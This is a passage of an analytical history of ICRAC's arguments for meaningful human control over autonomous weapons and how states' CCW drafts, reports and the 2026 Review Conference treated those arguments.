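ICRAC divided the duty of control into two parts. "Control in use" covers what the operator must do during an attack. An officer who approves targets without looking at them fails in this duty, however good the equipment. The targeting rules of humanitarian law and human rights law govern this part, and the rules on responsibility apply afterwards. "Control by design" covers the weapon itself, which its makers must design so that it cannot operate without meaningful human control. Even the most careful officer cannot make up for a weapon that no one has the means to stop. This part falls under the law that determines which weapons are legal.

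The terms came from the International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons, a group of researchers funded by the German foreign ministry. The panel presented its report at a side event on 9 April 2018, according to Digital Watch's *The human role in LAWS* (2018). Sharkey used the distinction in his statement two days later.

ICRAC's legal claim about weapon design changed between 2018 and 2019. In 2018 its speakers said that a weapon that nobody can sufficiently control is "illegal per se", meaning that existing law already forbids it in every use. In 2019 Asaro said that such a weapon "should be prohibited". The later claim is easier to defend because existing law forbids weapons that nobody can direct at a military target, but a machine might hit military targets reliably with no person in control. Opponents of a treaty could also have used the earlier claim to argue that a new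 ban would add little, since these weapons were already illegal.

Amoroso and Tamburrini wrote that a well-designed system should give operators information about its data processing in a form they can understand, and explain why it recommends an attack. In 2019 they thought that most deep neural networks could not meet these requirements, and concluded that weapons built on them were incompatible with meaningful control. An explanation helps the operator only if it reflects how the machine reached its recommendation. Today's AI can produce a fluent explanation of almost anything, and a plausible but wrong one could make automation bias worse.

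A design can sometimes be improved by making it do less. After their experiment, for example, Cummings and Guerlain decided that the next Tomahawk prototype would show all the usable missiles without recommending any.

### Two cases with twenty seconds

Two invented cases show what the three conditions add to the common demand for "a human in the loop". In the first, a program proposes targets and an operator approves 90 of them in 30 minutes, an average of 20 seconds each. In the second, a ship's radar detects a missile 6 km away, approaching at 300 metres per second, so it will arrive in 20 seconds. The ship's gun can fire automatically unless an officer stops it.

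The operator is in the loop, because nothing happens without approval. But 20 seconds is too short to study the surroundings of a house, ask who has entered it since the last photograph, and weigh the likely deaths against the military gain. The operator may be able to abort but has no time to find a reason to do so, so this arrangement allows neither adequate awareness nor deliberation.

The officer on the ship is not in the loop in the same sense, since the gun needs no approval to fire. The officer also has no time to deliberate about this missile, so the ship fails that condition too, if ICRAC means it literally. But the officer may have excellent awareness of an empty stretch of sea, and can switch the gun off. Much of the deliberation can also happen earlier, when the captain decides whether to turn on the automatic mode and checks for friendly aircraft nearby.

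If the test were whether a human is in the loop, the operator's work would pass and the ship's gun would be in doubt, which is probably the wrong way round. The missile sets the ship's time limit, and waiting could kill the crew. Commanders set the operator's pace. If they allowed five minutes for each target, the 90 decisions would take one person seven and a half hours, or fifteen people half an hour. The extra time or staff would be a real military burden, but armies can choose to accept it.

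### Weapons that already fire by themselves

One objection to ICRAC's conditions is that a strict rule would forbid the Phalanx, a ship's gun that many navies have used for decades. Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, treats it as arguably an autonomous weapon. Few governments would sign a treaty that deprived their sailors of this defence.

Amoroso and Tamburrini largely accepted this objection. They warned that a single strict rule could ban the Phalanx, Israel's Iron Dome and Germany's MANTIS, all of which shoot down incoming shells or missiles. They proposed levels 1 and 2 as the default, with exceptions that states would negotiate and write down as "if-then" rules. The exceptions would depend on the weapon's mission, where it operates and how it works:

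- Approval (level 3) could be enough if people had already chosen the target during planning, or in places without civilians, such as the high seas or a desert.
- A veto (level 4) could be enough only for purely defensive systems.
- Full autonomy (level 5) would never be acceptable.
- If a weapon learns, operates in a swarm or circles in search of targets, that would count in favour of stricter control.

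This was a considerable retreat from the *Guidelines*, in which Sharkey had rejected levels 3 and 4 outright, though ICRAC's members had been willing to exempt some defensive systems since their Berlin meeting in 2010. It also means that the computing technique affects how much control a weapon needs, even though it does not determine whether the weapon is autonomous.

The proposal is sensible, but a veto is a weak justification for the defensive exception because, as Amoroso and Tamburrini admit, some attacks come too fast for any human response. The better justification is that these weapons do a narrow job. The Red Cross observed in 2014 that autonomous weapons already in use tended to sit in fixed positions in simple, mostly unpopulated surroundings, and to fire at objects rather than people. Being defensive is not enough to justify an exception, because the Patriot was defensive too.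 An exception for incoming missiles should not extend to crewed aircraft.

The exceptions also mean that requiring meaningful human control is not the same as banning autonomous weapons. A Phalanx in automatic mode is autonomous under the Red Cross definition, but by Amoroso and Tamburrini's reasoning it can also be under meaningful human control. A treaty would therefore have to list its exceptions, and states would argue over each one.

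The British Brimstone missile is a harder case. One version can search for a target inside an area the operator has marked out. Amoroso and Tamburrini call it borderline but would not exempt it, because the missile makes the final choice. They point out that the first version worked only in this way and did not fit the British rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so in 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a modification that let a person pick the target with a laser.

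### Control through the whole chain of command

Other critics thought ICRAC was looking for control at the wrong stage. The Dutch government argued that commanders exercise control in a "wider loop", when they plan an operation, choose a weapon and set its limits. This is closer than ICRAC's view to how armed forces work. A pilot who drops a bomb often relies on analysts, lawyers and planners, and none of them has the "full" awareness of the target area that ICRAC's first condition requires, so the condition, taken literally, would forbid much ordinary bombing.

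ICRAC did not deny that the earlier stages matter. Chengeta asked states to work out what level of control the law requires at each "touch point" between people and machines. But Schwarz argued in 2018 that neither the design of a weapon nor its legal review counts as human control over an attack, and Asaro warned in 2019 against letting the complexity of military planning "throw a smoke screen" over the assessment of each target.

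Amoroso and Tamburrini gave the fullest reply. If planners have chosen a particular bridge, people have already made the targeting decision, and someone only needs to confirm that nothing important has changed. The Dutch approach works much less well when nobody has identified the target in advance. A weapon may circle for hours looking for enemy radars, and the planners cannot know what will be beside the one it finds.

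This answer is convincing for long searches over large areas but weaker for a two-minute search over open water, where the planner may know as much as an operator watching a screen. Amoroso and Tamburrini concede that limits on space and time could be enough if they are tight enough that every targeting decision is traceable to a person. That brings the dispute back to the point Article 36 made in 2013 about the size and length of the search.

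### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The United States used its own phrase, from a 2012 Pentagon directive that requires designs to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It defended this wording in *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a paper for the August session. The paper explained that the directive reflected a "deliberate decision" to permit weapons programmed to make "decisions" about targeting, and argued that no single level of judgment suits every context. It also described an aircraft system that takes over when a crash into the ground is imminent, then returns control to the pilot. In such a case, giving up control for a few seconds makes a person more likely to get the result they want.

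Some campaigners played down the difference in wording. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch told a side event that states spoke of control, judgment or intervention but shared a basic consensus, according to Digital Watch's *Meaningful human control of weapons systems*. ICRAC's speakers were more suspicious, and said that "appropriate human judgement", like "in the loop", was too broad to capture how people work with machines. Chengeta said that a definition of control, whatever name states used for it, is legally inadequate if it leaves nobody accountable for an unlawful attack.

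ICRAC was right that the American phrase leaves the required level of control open, since that depends on what counts as "appropriate". But "meaningful" is just as vague until its conditions are specified. Amoroso and Tamburrini agreed with the Americans that one formula cannot fit every weapon, but they disagreed about who should decide the level of control. The directive lets the Pentagon judge which level is appropriate, whereas the treaty ICRAC proposed would require a high level by default and allow a lower one only as an exception that other states had agreed to.

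### The eleven guiding principles

The Group of Governmental Experts agreed on ten "possible guiding principles" in August 2018 and added another a year later. In November 2019 the members of the CCW endorsed all eleven principles, which are not legally binding.

Several of the principles were close to what ICRAC had argued. States affirmed that humanitarian law applies fully to these weapons, and that people must remain responsible for decisions to use them, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. They also agreed not to describe the technology as if it were human, a mistake Sharkey had warned reporters about in 2013. Other principles call for legal reviews, risk assessments, and precautions against hacking and against terrorists acquiring the weapons. States also wanted to protect peaceful uses of the technology, which ICRAC had always said a ban would not harm.

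Other principles suited ICRAC's opponents. States agreed to consider how the technology might help armed forces comply with the law, a possibility that Arkin hoped for and the United States often raised. They also declared the CCW an appropriate forum for the subject, where any one of them could block a treaty.

The principle added in 2019 was the most relevant to ICRAC's work on control. It provides that interaction between people and machines should ensure compliance with the law, but may take various forms and happen at various stages of a weapon's life. How much interaction is needed depends on the circumstances and the weapon. The principle is much closer to the Dutch and American positions than to ICRAC's.

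The eleven principles do not include the phrase "meaningful human control" or the three conditions. States did not define autonomous weapons or prohibit any. A government could endorse all eleven principles, argue that its planners had exercised all the control the law requires, and field a weapon at Sharkey's level 5.

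## Later statements, the draft rules and ICRAC's influence, 2020–2026

ICRAC published very little addressed to governments in the five years after the 2019 sessions. ICRAC's news page lists Peter Asaro's August 2019 comments on the chair's draft, then no statement to governments until a submission to the UN Secretary-General in May 2024. Members may have made statements in Geneva that the group did not post.

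The texts ICRAC published in 2025 went to UN bodies outside the CCW. In April it answered the Secretary-General's request for views on military AI. In May Asaro and Matthew Bolton spoke at informal consultations on autonomous weapons at the General Assembly, where states vote and no single government has a veto. Bolton said the Group of Governmental Experts had not yet discussed several of the subjects raised there, which he thought showed what the new forum could offer.

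### Software that proposes targets

The April submission is about AI-enabled targeting, in which software analyses surveillance data and proposes people or buildings to attack. If a person then decides whether to attack, the software is not an autonomous weapon. But it creates the problem Noel Sharkey described in 2018, in which an operator approves a computer's suggestions too quickly.

ICRAC began with the data used to train such software. Someone has to classify people, buildings and patterns of daily life, using vague categories such as "operatives" or "affiliates" of an armed group. If nobody can say exactly who belongs in a category, a high accuracy score means little. ICRAC also argued that armies were moving from attacking people for what they are visibly doing to attacking them because they statistically resemble earlier suspects. Predictions from old data may fail as a battle changes.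 ICRAC cited Human Rights Watch's research on the Israeli military's use in Gaza of tools that relied on systematic surveillance of all Palestinian residents.

The submission's final concern was speed. ICRAC argued that producing more targets faster makes human judgement impossible or meaningless, and that the supposed need for speed rests on circular reasoning that feeds an arms race. It is right about the pressure on the people who check the targets. But an army could use the software to produce the same number of targets as before and spend the time it saves on checking them. The argument is therefore stronger against using the software to produce more targets faster than against the software itself. ICRAC concluded only that armies must keep AI out of targeting insofar as its use turns out to be contrary to international law.

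In ICRAC's *Statement on Technical Considerations in Open Informal Meeting at UNGA 1st Committee* (2025), Asaro told delegates that the tools for verifying AI systems did not yet exist and might be impossible to build. He added that AI systems need frequent updates to stay useful in a war, and that testers have to test again after each substantial update because it may break something they have already checked. This is a better argument than ICRAC's earlier predictions about what machines would never do, because it also applies to very capable systems.

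His claim that autonomous weapons would probably cause more civilian harm was weaker. He based it on the use of AI in current conflicts, particularly systems that list targets faster than people can check them. But those systems show the effects of poor human checking, not how a weapon performs alone.

### Tanks, bridges and soldiers

In his statement on ethics the same day, Asaro started from a two-tier approach that he credited to the Red Cross, in which states would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. A regulated weapon could choose its own targets if they were military objects by nature, such as military vehicles and installations, and if people could safely supervise it.

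Other objects, such as a bridge that carries both commuters and tanks, become lawful targets only because of how an enemy uses them. Asaro opposed any automated targeting of such objects because attacking them requires a judgement of proportionality. Someone has to weigh the target's military value against its value to a family or a community, and above all against the lives at risk. He argued that these values are not numbers, so any numbers programmers assign to them are arbitrary. If an algorithm learns them from data, in his view, people have given up responsibility for deciding what a life is worth.

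Human commanders have no common unit for comparing a bridge with a life either, and two careful commanders may disagree. Asaro answers that people, unlike machines, understand these values from living a human life. This is a reason to make a person responsible for the choice, but it does not show that the person will choose better than a machine.

His rule also leaves a gap when civilians are near the target. A tank is a military object wherever it stands, but attacking one next to a block of flats requires the same weighing of civilian lives as attacking the bridge. A treaty would therefore have to limit where a weapon could be used as well as what it could target.

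Asaro opposed any autonomous weapon that targets people. He conceded that one could argue infantry are legally military objects by nature, as tanks are, but he objected on moral grounds. He argued that force in war is meant to reduce the enemy's ability to fight, and killing is only a means to that end. An attack on a tank serves this aim even if the crew die. But engineers who design a machine to recognise and attack people make killing the goal, and they authorise the deaths before anyone has judged whether a particular person should die. He feared that once people accepted this on the battlefield, they would accept it elsewhere.

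The distinction is a fine one, since the tank's crew die just as predictably, and a designer could reply that a weapon that recognises armed soldiers is also aimed at the threat they pose. A more practical reason to treat people differently is that soldiers who surrender, or are too badly wounded to fight, are no longer lawful targets, and a machine would have to recognise this from a gesture or posture. That reason would weaken if machines became good at recognising surrender and injury, but Asaro's would not.

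### How far ICRAC's position moved

In 2015 ICRAC wanted to prohibit every weapon that lacked human control over individual attacks. In March 2019 Asaro was still telling states that genuine meaningful human control would, by definition, rule out using autonomous weapons. In 2025 he was discussing which autonomous weapons a treaty could permit.

ICRAC's members had long accepted some exceptions, mainly for defence, but the one Asaro discussed in 2025 covers weapons used to attack. In 2019 Amoroso and Tamburrini would not exempt Britain's Brimstone missile when it picks its own target. The approach Asaro described might allow the missile to do so if it searched only for tanks and someone supervised the search.

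Asaro did not explain how this fits with ICRAC's three conditions for control, which require a person to think about each attack. He may have been adapting to the proposal most likely to succeed in the talks, without giving up the stricter one. If ICRAC does now accept the two-tier approach, it has given up a large part of the ban it originally sought.

### The rolling text and the three conditions

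In 2024 the chair of the Group of Governmental Experts, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, introduced a "rolling text", a draft set of elements for an instrument, which he revised as the talks went on. The December 2025 version, the Group's *Rolling text* (2025), follows the two-tier approach. States would prohibit the use of autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, that cause unnecessary suffering or that otherwise cannot comply with humanitarian law. They would also prohibit the use of any whose effects they could not anticipate and limit as the law requires. Any other autonomous weapon would need "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

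The phrase looks like a compromise between the campaigners' "human control" and the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment". It also goes against Sharkey's 2018 argument that a weapon under meaningful human control is no longer autonomous, because the drafters expected people to control weapons that choose their own targets.

The measures for achieving this control partly match ICRAC's three conditions:

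| ICRAC's condition for each attack | Closest measure in the December 2025 text | What is weaker |
|---|---|---|
| Full awareness of the target area, including any changes since planning | Limits on target types, area, duration and number of engagements, so that those responsible can anticipate the effects | Nobody has to observe the area during the attack |
| Active thought about the attack, with time to deliberate | A human assessment of legal obligations, with due regard for ethics | No minimum time, and no explicit duty to assess each attack separately |
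| A means to suspend or abort the attack quickly | Timely deactivation "and/or" a mechanism such as self-destruction | A weapon that nobody can stop may qualify if it later destroys itself |

A commander might send a drone to search for tanks in a deserted area five kilometres across, allowing it to search for an hour and attack three times before destroying itself. If the commander has assessed the likely effects beforehand, the mission could satisfy all the measures in the table. But it would fail ICRAC's conditions, because nobody has to look at the targets before the drone attacks. The drafters relied on limits that people set in advance, much as Article 36 had suggested in 2013.

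On other points the draft was closer to what ICRAC wanted. Under the draft, states should take measures against automation bias, and must take the requirements into account when designing and developing weapons, which resembles ICRAC's "control by design". The drafters kept the word "lethal", which ICRAC had tried to remove from the mandate in 2013, but specified that it also covers weapons used only to injure people or damage objects.

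The draft did not ban targeting people. Under its terms, states should restrict the targets of autonomous weapons to "military objects", but it omitted Asaro's qualification "by nature", so a government could argue that a bridge used by enemy tanks was included. The draft did not cover software that only proposes targets.

Help for victims, the subject of Bolton's statement in May 2025, was also missing. He said weapons treaties had included duties to assist victims and clean up contaminated land for almost thirty years. He asked who would deal with the pollution if an autonomous weapon sank a ship, and how a civilian injured by an armed drone would get medical care and see those responsible prosecuted. He admitted that there were few victims so far, but said some states and armed groups would probably remain outside any treaty. He advised against simply copying clauses from older treaties,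 because new clauses should fill gaps in the law without undermining existing duties.

### What states cut in September 2026

Support for turning the draft into a treaty grew quickly. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate based on the rolling text, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025). A year later, Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) put the number at 76, including 70 of the CCW's 128 members. But the group needed consensus to adopt its report, so the states that opposed a treaty could insist on changes.

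The chair, In den Bosch, made one large cut himself. The December draft had told states to refrain from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law. On 3 September 2026 he explained that he had removed the paragraph on these matters because some delegations would not accept "shall", which implies a treaty, while "should" might weaken duties that states already have. The UN's transcript of the session, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), records that Austria and Brazil regretted the loss.

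The group adopted its report by consensus in the early hours of 5 September, though the official date is 4 September because delegates had stopped the clock. Human Rights Watch reported that states including Russia and the United States had insisted on changes that weakened the report. The final version no longer mentioned design and development, which had been the closest counterpart to ICRAC's "control by design". It also omitted the earlier references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, which help an operator understand what a weapon will do and help investigators find out afterwards why it did it.

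ICRAC considers its moral argument the most fundamental, but the draft's reference to ethics disappeared in stages. In May 2025 Asaro praised a passage under which a human would assess "legal obligations and ethical considerations". By December the human had to assess only the legal obligations, and states had to ensure "due regard" for ethics. In September 2026 states removed the "due regard" requirement too.

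Delegates also changed the wording on control, from "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment". Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement to the session, had urged them to put "human" before both "control" and "judgment". Greece preferred the old wording but accepted the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. Turkey's reservation was more serious. According to a UN transcript, its delegate said for the record that the phrase set no new legal standard and did not require constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. A government that shares this reading could accept the report and still field weapons that choose their own targets.

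States did agree on how to characterise autonomous weapons, which they had failed to do in 2019. In den Bosch recorded that the characterisation depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. It would cover a weapon that chooses its own targets from a class, such as tanks, but not one sent against a particular formation that people have identified. Amoroso and Tamburrini had made much the same distinction in 2019.

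The report also affirmed that compliance with the law requires human control and judgment, and included restrictions on systems that cannot comply. This is more than the 2019 guiding principles contained. In den Bosch called it "a monumental result" when he presented the report a week later. Austria found the report well below expectations but solid enough to serve as a basis for negotiations, according to the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of the preparatory meeting.

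### The Review Conference of November 2026

The Review Conference had to decide what to do with the report. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that states start negotiating rules. Austria had warned in September that another mandate for discussion would not settle the remaining disputes.

Russia told the same September meeting that it saw no convincing reason for new restrictions. In its view, autonomous weapons could improve compliance with humanitarian law, and each state should decide what form human control takes. The United States also held that existing law was enough, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint. Both countries had held these positions for years, and under the consensus rule either could block an agreement.

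*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened. Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening the key words were in square brackets, the usual sign of disagreement, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". At about two o'clock on Saturday morning the text still provided for negotiating an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both parts, and by half past three both had been removed. Magnus Løvold belongs to Lex International, a group that wants a treaty. The final bargaining took place behind closed doors, so his account of who objected to what relies partly on hearsay.

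States will "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028, but they have not decided whether it will be binding. A state that opposes a treaty can now take part in the work for two years and refuse binding rules at the end. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could see the glass as half full or half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Elke Schwarz, who had delivered ICRAC statements in 2018, called it a "damp squib" that threatened human control.

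### What can be traced to ICRAC

ICRAC's contribution to the Stop Killer Robots campaign is easier to document than its effect on states. It helped found the campaign, organised the Scientists' Call, and supplied speakers who understood robots. By 2024 the campaign had more than 250 member organisations and academic partners, and ICRAC had become one specialist among many. In its 2025 submission on military AI, ICRAC endorsed the campaign's submission in full and added detail about targeting.

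The campaign's policy changed along with ICRAC's. In 2013 it called for a pre-emptive ban on fully autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots' *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General* (2024) called for a treaty that would guarantee meaningful human control and reject "the automation of killing". In 2026 the campaign presented the rolling text, which combines prohibitions and regulations, as a starting point for negotiations, and Human Rights Watch praised that structure.

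Amoroso and Tamburrini's 2019 paper had suggested a similar approach, with a strict default and negotiated exceptions. But the similarity does not prove that the campaign took its ideas from ICRAC, and Asaro himself credited the two-tier approach to the Red Cross. In August 2026 the Red Cross (2026) was still arguing for the two limits Asaro had supported, a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a rule limiting the rest to military objectives by nature. On this point the Red Cross seems to have influenced ICRAC more than ICRAC influenced the Red Cross.

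Most of the parts of the states' drafts that resemble ICRAC's arguments have other plausible sources. Article 36 coined "meaningful human control" and stressed limits on area and duration. The Martens Clause, which ICRAC often cited, has been in the CCW's preamble since 1980. Automation bias was well known to psychologists and engineers before Sharkey explained it to delegates. If ICRAC had shaped the wording directly, its influence should be easiest to see in its more distinctive demands, but these had less success. States never adopted its requirement of time to deliberate before each attack, and the language closest to control by design disappeared in the final week.

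Other organisations were also more visible than ICRAC at the end. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch addressed the last session of the Group of Governmental Experts, and In den Bosch thanked the Red Cross by name but civil society and academia only in general terms. ICRAC's members may still have advised delegations in private, and some diplomats may have learned from its early briefings how to think about human control. Such influence would be hard to detect in a draft that states rewrote for three years.
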